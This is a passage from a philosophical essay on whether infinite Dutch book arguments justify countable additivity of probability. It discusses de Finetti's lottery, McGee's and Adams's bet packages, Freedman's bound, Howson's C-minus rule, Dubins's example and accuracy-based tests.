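The apple is not a close parallel to the lottery, however, because Eve's expulsion is a penalty for taking infinitely many pieces, not the sum of the effects of single pieces. The agent's loss in the lottery is just the total of the wins and losses on the separate bets. McGee's package is a better parallel because its balance is also such a total. If it is legitimate, Adams can't treat every infinite sure loss as evidence of irrationality. But he never claimed that every infinite package counts, so he could reply that his condition already excludes McGee's.

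### What counts as one bet

Adams's condition applies to bets on single events at the agent's betting price, but each of McGee's bets after the first involves two events and so must be split. Bet 3, for example, splits into a sale of 12 units on E₂ for 3, a purchase of 32 units on E₃ for 4, and a bonus of 1 that makes up the difference. In bet n + 1, the agent sells for n + 1 and buys for n + 2. If the first tails comes on toss 1, all the bets on later tosses fail, and the agent gains the price of each bet sold and loses the price of each bet bought. The absolute gains and losses then include 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 + …, which is infinite. The same happens in every other outcome, so Adams's condition excludes the package. Easwaran points out that Williamson's limit on the total price has the same effect, because McGee's construction requires the agent to spend an infinite amount on bets at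 the start.

Both exclusions depend on splitting the bets. If each of McGee's contracts counts as one bet, no money changes hands at the start and at most three contracts pay anything. If the first tails comes on toss 2, the absolute total is 1 + 12 + 12 = 25. If it comes on toss 10, the total is 22,529, which is still finite. Counted this way, the package meets Adams's condition.

There is an argument for splitting the bets. The purchase on E₁ in bet 1 cancels the sale on E₁ in bet 2, the purchase on E₂ in bet 2 cancels the sale in bet 3, and so on. If the agent and the opponent settle the pieces in these pairs, only a bonus of 1 per bet remains, and the agent's gains grow without limit. The same pieces therefore produce either a loss of 1 or an unlimited gain, depending on how they are arranged. Absolute convergence was meant to prevent this kind of ambiguity.

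But nobody pays those prices of 3, 4 and 5. The only payments are the ones in the table, and they add up to −1 in any order. An opponent can offer these contracts as they stand, and an agent willing to bet on single events has no obvious reason to refuse a contract that combines two such bets. So Adams's condition excludes McGee's package only with a further rule about how to divide contracts into bets.

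Beam's ceiling works without that rule. Even with whole contracts, the totals of 25, 22,529 and so on have no upper limit, while the total for Adams's own package never exceeds 3. The ceiling therefore separates the two packages however one counts the bets, so Beam's worry that it was artificial looks less serious.

### Freedman's bound

The statistician David Freedman proposed a looser limit in lecture notes from 2003, which Lopez-Wild discusses. Let the running balance be the agent's total after the first n bets. Freedman admits an infinite package if

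1. the running balance approaches a definite limit in every outcome, and
2. there is a fixed number L such that the running balance stays between −L and L, at every stage and in every outcome.

When these packages are added to the finite ones, Adams's package provides a Dutch book against any agent whose prices are not countably additive. If the agent first buys the bet on A and then sells the bets on the parts of A one by one, the running balance stays between −1 and 1.

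Countably additive agents cannot lose in every outcome if the running balance is bounded in this way. By the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result in measure theory, the expected running balance then approaches the expected final balance. The expected running balance is 0 at every stage because the bets are fair, so the expected final balance is also 0, which would be impossible if every outcome were a loss.

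McGee's package fails the test because the running balance can reach (n + 1)2ⁿ − 1 after n bets, which eventually exceeds any L. It still fails if the bets are grouped into larger contracts of finitely many consecutive bets each, because grouping only skips some stages of the running balance, and the remaining ones still grow without limit. The reordered coin bets also fail, because the agent may be ahead or behind by 2ⁿ/n before their payoffs cancel.

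A bound on payoffs could be criticized as just a convenient way to exclude awkward cases. Lopez-Wild defends one by noting that any real gambler or casino has a finite amount of money. Arntzenius and colleagues would resist a general ban on unbounded values. They imagine Methuselah, who would prefer any chance of a longer life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, provided the extension was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they require a scale of value with no upper limit. Freedman's rule allows such preferences because it limits only which packages can count as evidence against an agent.

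They also argue that unbounded values do not really cause the trouble. The opponent could split each coin bet into pieces with a possible loss of one dollar and offer every piece to a different person. Each person would then have a small favourable bet, and the opponent would still be sure to profit. But no individual would face a sure loss, so there would be no Dutch book against anyone. If one agent took all the pieces, the agent's running balance would again be unbounded.

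### Avoidable losses and convergence in mean

Lopez-Wild's preprint, posted in May 2026, uses Freedman's theorem to answer Pettigrew. Lopez-Wild agrees that vulnerability to some infinite package is no sign of irrationality, since countably additive agents are vulnerable too. Lopez-Wild proposes that a sure loss counts against an agent only if it is avoidable, and that only packages that converge in mean are relevant. A package converges in mean if the expected value of its running balance approaches the expected value of its final balance. McGee's package does not, because its expected running balance is 1, 2, 3 and so on, while its final balance is −1. Lopez-Wild claims that some package that converges in mean is a Dutch book against an agent if and only if the agent's prices are not countably additive.

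That claim is mistaken if the expected values come from the agent's own prices. For any finitely additive agent, every finite package of fair bets has an expected balance of 0, so an infinite package of fair bets converges in mean only if its final balance has an expected value of 0. But if the agent loses at least ε in every outcome, that expected value is −ε or lower, so the package cannot converge in mean, whether or not the agent is countably additive.

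In de Finetti's lottery, an agent who gives away a bet on every ticket has an expected running balance of 0 at each stage but a final balance of −1. Lopez-Wild excludes McGee's package for this kind of mismatch between running and final balances, and the same test excludes Adams's.

The claim still fails if sure losses need no minimum size. In de Finetti's lottery, the sales of 1/n units on ticket n converge in mean, because their expected balance is 0 throughout. But in the lottery that begins with a coin toss, ticket 1 has a price of 1/4. Any package that loses in every outcome must lose some amount c when ticket 1 wins, so its expected value is at most −c/4. A package of fair bets that converges in mean has an expected value of 0, so it cannot produce a sure loss here, even though the agent's prices are merely finitely additive. Lopez-Wild's formulation makes matters worse by using bets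 at better than the betting price. The expected running balance is then positive and rising, while a sure loss can never have a positive expected value.

The mistake arises because Lopez-Wild uses the dominated convergence theorem, which requires countably additive probabilities, to show that Freedman's packages converge in mean. One could instead calculate the expected values with different probabilities, such as 1/2ⁿ for ticket n. The expected running balance in de Finetti's lottery would then be −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on, which does approach −1. But those are not the agent's probabilities, and de Finetti would ask why the agent should be judged by them.

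Freedman's bound avoids this problem because it refers only to amounts of money. In de Finetti's lottery the running balance is always 0 or −1, so the package counts, whatever probabilities anyone assigns. Lopez-Wild's reply to Pettigrew can therefore use Freedman's packages instead of those that converge in mean. Countably additive agents avoid every sure loss in this class but merely finitely additive agents do not, so McGee's bets no longer show that both kinds of agent are equally exposed to sure loss.

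The appeal to avoidable losses still needs a qualification. By Stern and Kadane's theorem, agents with finitely many atoms are safe even under the permissive rule that admits reordered sums. So the agent who believes the coin is fair could, in principle, avoid losing on those packages by becoming certain that tails will come within the first hundred tosses. If every avoidable loss were a sign of irrationality, it would be irrational to believe that a coin is fair on every toss. Presumably a loss should count only if the agent can avoid it without giving up a reasonable opinion. But de Finetti could say the same about his lottery, where the agent can avoid the loss only by favouring some finite batch of tickets over all the others.

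## Whether infinitely many fair bets make a fair package

A limit on payoffs rules out McGee's bets, but de Finetti's objection to Adams applies however small the payoffs are. Adams's proof depends on the premise that an agent who counts every bet in a package as fair must also count the whole package as fair. McGee's bets show that this premise does not hold for all infinite packages, though it could be restricted to those that meet Adams's condition or Freedman's bound. De Finetti accepted the premise for finite packages, but he thought that anyone who extends it to infinite ones has already assumed countable additivity.

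### The charge of circularity

Howson reconstructed this charge in a 2008 paper on de Finetti, and it is easy to check. Let A be the union of the mutually exclusive events A₁, A₂, …. One-unit bets on all the Aᵢ together pay the same as a one-unit bet on A. The agent's price for that payoff is P(A), but the package premise sets it at P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …. The premise therefore requires P(A) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …, which is countable additivity, and the derivation uses neither the opponent nor the sure loss.

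The same derivation works for two incompatible events. A bet on A and a bet on B together pay what a bet on "A or B" pays, so the premise that finite packages of fair bets are fair already contains finite additivity. If Adams's argument for countable additivity is circular, then so is de Finetti's argument for finite additivity. Howson later allowed that the premise may be hardly more questionable for infinite packages than for finite ones.

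The conclusion of any valid argument follows from its premises, so the charge of begging the question is serious only if nobody has a reason to believe the premise apart from the conclusion. Skyrms offers such a reason, which is that an agent should not put two values on one payoff merely because it is described in two ways. Easwaran takes from Skyrms a version of the argument that uses bets at better than the betting price, and finds it hinted at in Spielman's 1977 paper. This version doesn't affect the charge, because it replaces the premise with "a package of favourable bets is favourable", which de Finetti would also reject for infinite packages.

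De Finetti therefore has to explain how infinite packages differ from finite ones. One difference, as Howson notes, is that theories like Leonard Savage's, which derive probabilities from an agent's preferences, yield finite additivity but need a separate continuity postulate for countable additivity. So the premise that infinitely many fair bets make a fair package is an extra assumption, though that alone is no reason to think it false.

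### Does consistency have to be compact?

Howson's 2008 paper tried to explain the difference using logic. First-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", is compact, which means that every inconsistent set of sentences has a finite part that is already inconsistent. De Finetti's test for prices is similar, because any set of prices that fails it has a finite part that already produces the loss. Adams's test lacks this property. In de Finetti's lottery, no finite selection of the prices leads to a loss, but the whole set does.

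Compactness is useful in practice because it keeps de Finetti's agents out of the position of Stern and Kadane's agent. That agent's prices for "below 1/2", "below 1/3" and so on were safe from infinite packages, but the agent could not safely price the intervals between those bounds.

But ordinary belief is not always compact. Suppose someone believes outright that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket, and also that some ticket will win. Any finite number of these beliefs could be true together, but they can't all be true. Stating that some ticket will win takes an infinitely long "or" sentence. Howson points out that logicians have studied systems with infinitely long "and" and "or" sentences since the 1950s, and that logical consequence is well defined in these systems although compactness fails.

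A finitist can answer that the agent in the lottery gives "ticket 1 will lose" a price of 1 without believing it outright, and still regards it as possibly false. Most people treat "the point is not exactly 0.5" the same way when someone draws a point between 0 and 1. I think this answer shows that the agent isn't plainly contradicting itself. But it also weakens the argument from compactness, because if a price of 1 is not a belief, the logic of belief is a poor guide to how prices must behave.

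### Few bets, small stakes and short lives

De Finetti called the package premise "the hypothesis of rigidity with respect to risk" and admitted that it is strictly false, because people dislike risk. According to Howson, de Finetti thought it close enough to the truth for his own purposes, since the stakes can be small and his argument needs at most three bets at a time (on A, on B, and on "A or B"). To cover a million events, he can add them one at a time without using more than three bets at once. No sequence of such steps reaches an infinite union, so Adams needs a stronger premise.

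But risk cannot explain the loss in the lottery. The agent loses exactly one stake on Adams's package, however small the stake, so with one-cent bets the agent is sure to lose one cent.

Tiny departures from fairness might add up over infinitely many bets, but not in de Finetti's lottery, where giving away a bet with probability 0 leaves the agent's expected utility exactly the same. In the lottery that begins with a coin toss, the tickets have prices of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and each sale carries a little risk. An agent with 1,000 dollars whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common model of risk aversion, needs an extra payment to accept a small bet. That payment is about the bet's variance divided by twice the agent's wealth. The variances of all the one-dollar sales add up to 5/12, so the extra payments total about 0.0002 dollars, far less than the 50 cents the agent loses.

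A more obvious objection is that nobody can make infinitely many bets, and Adams granted that the idea is unrealistic. Stern and Kadane reply with the strategy "bet on heads until heads is observed". A gambler who follows it makes only finitely many bets if heads ever comes up, but no number of bets fixed in advance is sure to be enough.

An opponent could use a similar strategy in the lottery. Suppose an official checks the tickets in order, and before each check the agent gives the opponent a free bet that pays one unit if that ticket wins. After learning that the first hundred tickets have lost, the agent still prices a bet on the next one at 0, and so keeps giving bets away. If ticket 5,000 wins, the agent has made 5,000 bets and lost one unit. The agent has an odd defense. For any deadline, the agent assigns probability 1 to the winning ticket turning up later, and so expects to die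 before losing anything.

The opponent could avoid the wait by putting all the infinitely many bets into a single contract. But the agent can read the contract, see that it guarantees a loss, and refuse to sign. De Finetti's agent thus accepts any finite number of the bets but rejects the contract that contains them all. Practical limits on betting do not settle whether it is inconsistent to do both.

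### What it costs to reject countable additivity

The mathematician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example that produces a sure loss with only two bets. It uses the same kind of draw as the coin-toss lottery, in which ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ after heads and every ticket has probability 0 after tails. Someone announces the winning number but not how the coin landed. If the number is 3, the agent should now be certain of heads, because "heads and 3" had probability 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 and "tails and 3" had probability 0. The same is true of every other number, so the agent begins with a probability of 1/2 for tails and knows that it will drop to 0 whatever number is announced.

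An opponent can sell the agent a bet on tails for 0.5 before the draw and buy it back for 0 afterwards, so the agent loses 0.5 in every outcome. De Finetti could object that this plan includes a separate resale for each possible number, and so infinitely many conditional bets. But the agent need not commit to any of them in advance. An agent who updates by conditioning on the number drawn will accept the one resale the opponent then offers.

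De Finetti replied that such results seem "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He recommended choosing a threshold, then betting on heads if the number drawn is at or below it and on tails if it is above. With a threshold of 10, the agent's probability of being right, judged before the draw, is about 0.9995. The revised probabilities make heads the better bet whatever number is drawn, but always betting on heads gives a probability of only 0.5. Howson accepts that de Finetti's betting rule is sound but objects that it does not resolve the conflict between the earlier and later probabilities. He had once concluded that Bayesians should give up conditionalisation, the rule for revising probabilities that produces the conflict. He later called that "a strategy of despair", because conditionalisation is how Bayesians explain learning from experience.

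His later solution is to rule out the prices instead. His "C-minus rule" requires that if each of countably many propositions has probability 1, so does the proposition that they are all true. In Dubins's example, "if ticket n won, the coin landed heads" has probability 1 for every n. Together these propositions imply heads, so the rule would give heads a probability of 1, not 1/2. The rule also excludes de Finetti's lottery, where "ticket n loses" has probability 1 for every n.

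The C-minus rule is weaker than countable additivity, as the coin-toss lottery shows. Suppose an agent has prices for every set of tickets but none for the coin. Every ticket has a positive price, so the only event with a price of 1 is that some ticket wins, and the agent's prices satisfy the rule. But the ticket prices add up to only 1/2, so Adams's package still costs the agent 0.5. The rule therefore answers Dubins but doesn't replace Adams's argument, and Howson leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity as well.

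He also has to stop the rule at countable collections, or it would exclude the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. He defends this limit by arguing that people only measure a quantity to within some interval, and that no interval divides into more than countably many smaller ones. A fact about measurement seems a strange basis for a rule about consistency. Finitists can add that countable additivity does not remove every case like Dubins's. It prevents such cases when the possible announcements form a sequence, but Howson cites a 1984 result by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that similar conflicts arise with uncountably many possibilities.

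Easwaran makes an objection that doesn't involve betting, by comparing de Finetti's lottery with a draw in which ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ. Every ticket is more likely to win in the second draw, so every ticket-holder would want to switch, although each draw has exactly one winner. Easwaran proposes that two genuine probability functions can never be related in this way. A finitist might reply that this only restates countable additivity, since whenever the ticket probabilities add up to less than 1, one can raise all of them by sharing out the remainder. Even so, it is hard to see what the ticket-holders could all gain by switching.

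Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish argued in 1983 that mere finite additivity also conflicts with de Finetti's method of deriving beliefs from preferences, unless there are prizes whose value is the same whatever happens. In the lottery, a voucher worth 1/n dollars if ticket n wins illustrates the problem. Like the package of 1/n-unit sales, the voucher has an expected value of 0 for the agent, although it is sure to be worth something, so the agent would give it away. De Finetti does not count this as incoherent, because the loss in dollars can be arbitrarily small. But if the loss is measured in vouchers, the agent loses exactly one whichever ticket wins, so a single transaction produces a uniform loss.

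De Finetti can reply that dollars are the right unit because vouchers vary in value. But a dollar is also worth more in some circumstances than in others, and he would need a way to identify a prize of constant value before he could infer anyone's probabilities. A finitist could instead stop deriving beliefs from preferences, but would then lose the betting argument for finite additivity too.

Finitists accept these drawbacks because they want a rational agent to be free to treat all the tickets alike. Liu (2019), in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism*, asks why open-mindedness or symmetry should constrain a decision maker. For example, Liu compares 1,729 with a prime number of 23,249,425 digits. Before that prime was discovered, hardly anyone could have thought the two numbers equally likely to be chosen. The example makes indifference look less natural, but de Finetti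 needs to claim only that it is permissible.

### Bartha's swaps

Bartha tries to keep the tickets equally likely without giving each a price of 0. On this proposal, the agent has no betting price for a single ticket, only a relative betting quotient for each pair. The quotient of B relative to A is the number k that makes the following contract fair: the agent receives k if A occurs and pays 1 if B occurs. For any two tickets, k is 1, so the agent will swap a bet on either for a bet on the other. The agent can still have an ordinary price of 0.5 for "an even-numbered ticket wins".

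Adams's package now cannot be assembled, because the agent has no price at which to sell a bet on ticket 1. Bartha calls countable additivity "inapplicable rather than violated" here, but it still constrains any ordinary prices the agent has.

An opponent can nevertheless construct a sure loss from swaps alone. Suppose the agent accepts two contracts for every n. In both, the agent pays 1 if ticket n wins. The first pays the agent 1 if ticket 2n wins, and the second pays the agent 1 if ticket 2n + 1 wins. Each contract is fair by the agent's own quotients.

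| Winning ticket | Agent pays | Agent receives | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Any later ticket | 2 | 1 | −1 |

If any ticket after the first wins, one earlier pair of contracts gains 1 and the ticket's own pair loses 2. At most three contracts pay anything in any outcome, so if each contract counts as one bet, the package satisfies Adams's condition, Beam's ceiling and Freedman's bound. The objection that the contracts should be split into bets on single tickets fails because this agent has no prices for those bets.

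Bartha discusses a different problem raised by John Norton, who showed that relabelling the tickets can give the same set a probability of both 1/2 and 1/4. Bartha answers that only some rearrangements preserve probability, such as reordering finitely many tickets or shifting them all by a fixed number. That answer doesn't help here, because the package requires only that single tickets be equally likely. To escape the loss, Bartha would have to reject the package premise for infinitely many swaps. But he relies on the same premise for infinitely many ordinary bets when he requires ordinary prices to be countably additive.

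### Inconsistent belief or imprudent betting

Frank Ramsey mentioned the sure loss only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes considerable debate about what he meant it to show. If the point is that the agent would lose money, the agent in the lottery can avoid the loss by refusing the infinite contract, without changing any probabilities. If the sure loss is instead a sign of inconsistent beliefs, they remain inconsistent after the agent refuses the contract, but one would expect the inconsistency to show up in tests that involve no betting.

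De Finetti came to prefer a test that scores probabilities for accuracy, because people may bet strategically. The Brier score penalises each probability by the square of its distance from the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. For finitely many propositions, he proved that prices are coherent exactly when no other set of numbers has a smaller total penalty in every outcome.

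In his lottery, the agent's penalty is always 1, all of it from the winning ticket. Suppose a rival gives ticket n a probability of 1/2ⁿ. The rival's penalty is 0.33 if ticket 1 wins and 0.83 if ticket 2 wins, but 1.08 if ticket 3 wins, and it stays above 1 for every later ticket. Any other rival has the same problem. If ticket m wins, a rival with probabilities q₁, q₂, … has a penalty of

1 − 2qₘ + (q₁² + q₂² + …).

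If the sum of squares is infinite, so is the penalty. If the sum is finite, qₘ must shrink towards 0 as m grows while the sum stays fixed, so the penalty exceeds 1 for large enough m. So no rival beats the agent in every outcome, even though the agent loses on Adams's package in every outcome.

The result depends on counting every ticket's error equally. If the error on ticket n is multiplied by 2ⁿ, the rival with probabilities 1/2ⁿ does better by exactly 1 in every outcome. Howson notes that arguments from accuracy seem to need some further assumption to reach countable additivity, and weighting errors this way would be one such assumption.

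With finitely many bets, a sure loss and an avoidable inaccuracy occur together, so it matters little which we treat as the real fault. With infinitely many, one can occur without the other, and a sure loss is evidence of inconsistent belief only for someone who already accepts that the value of the whole package is the sum of the values of its bets. Dubins's example is harder for de Finetti to answer, because an agent who foresees giving up a belief whatever the evidence has a problem even if no one offers a bet.
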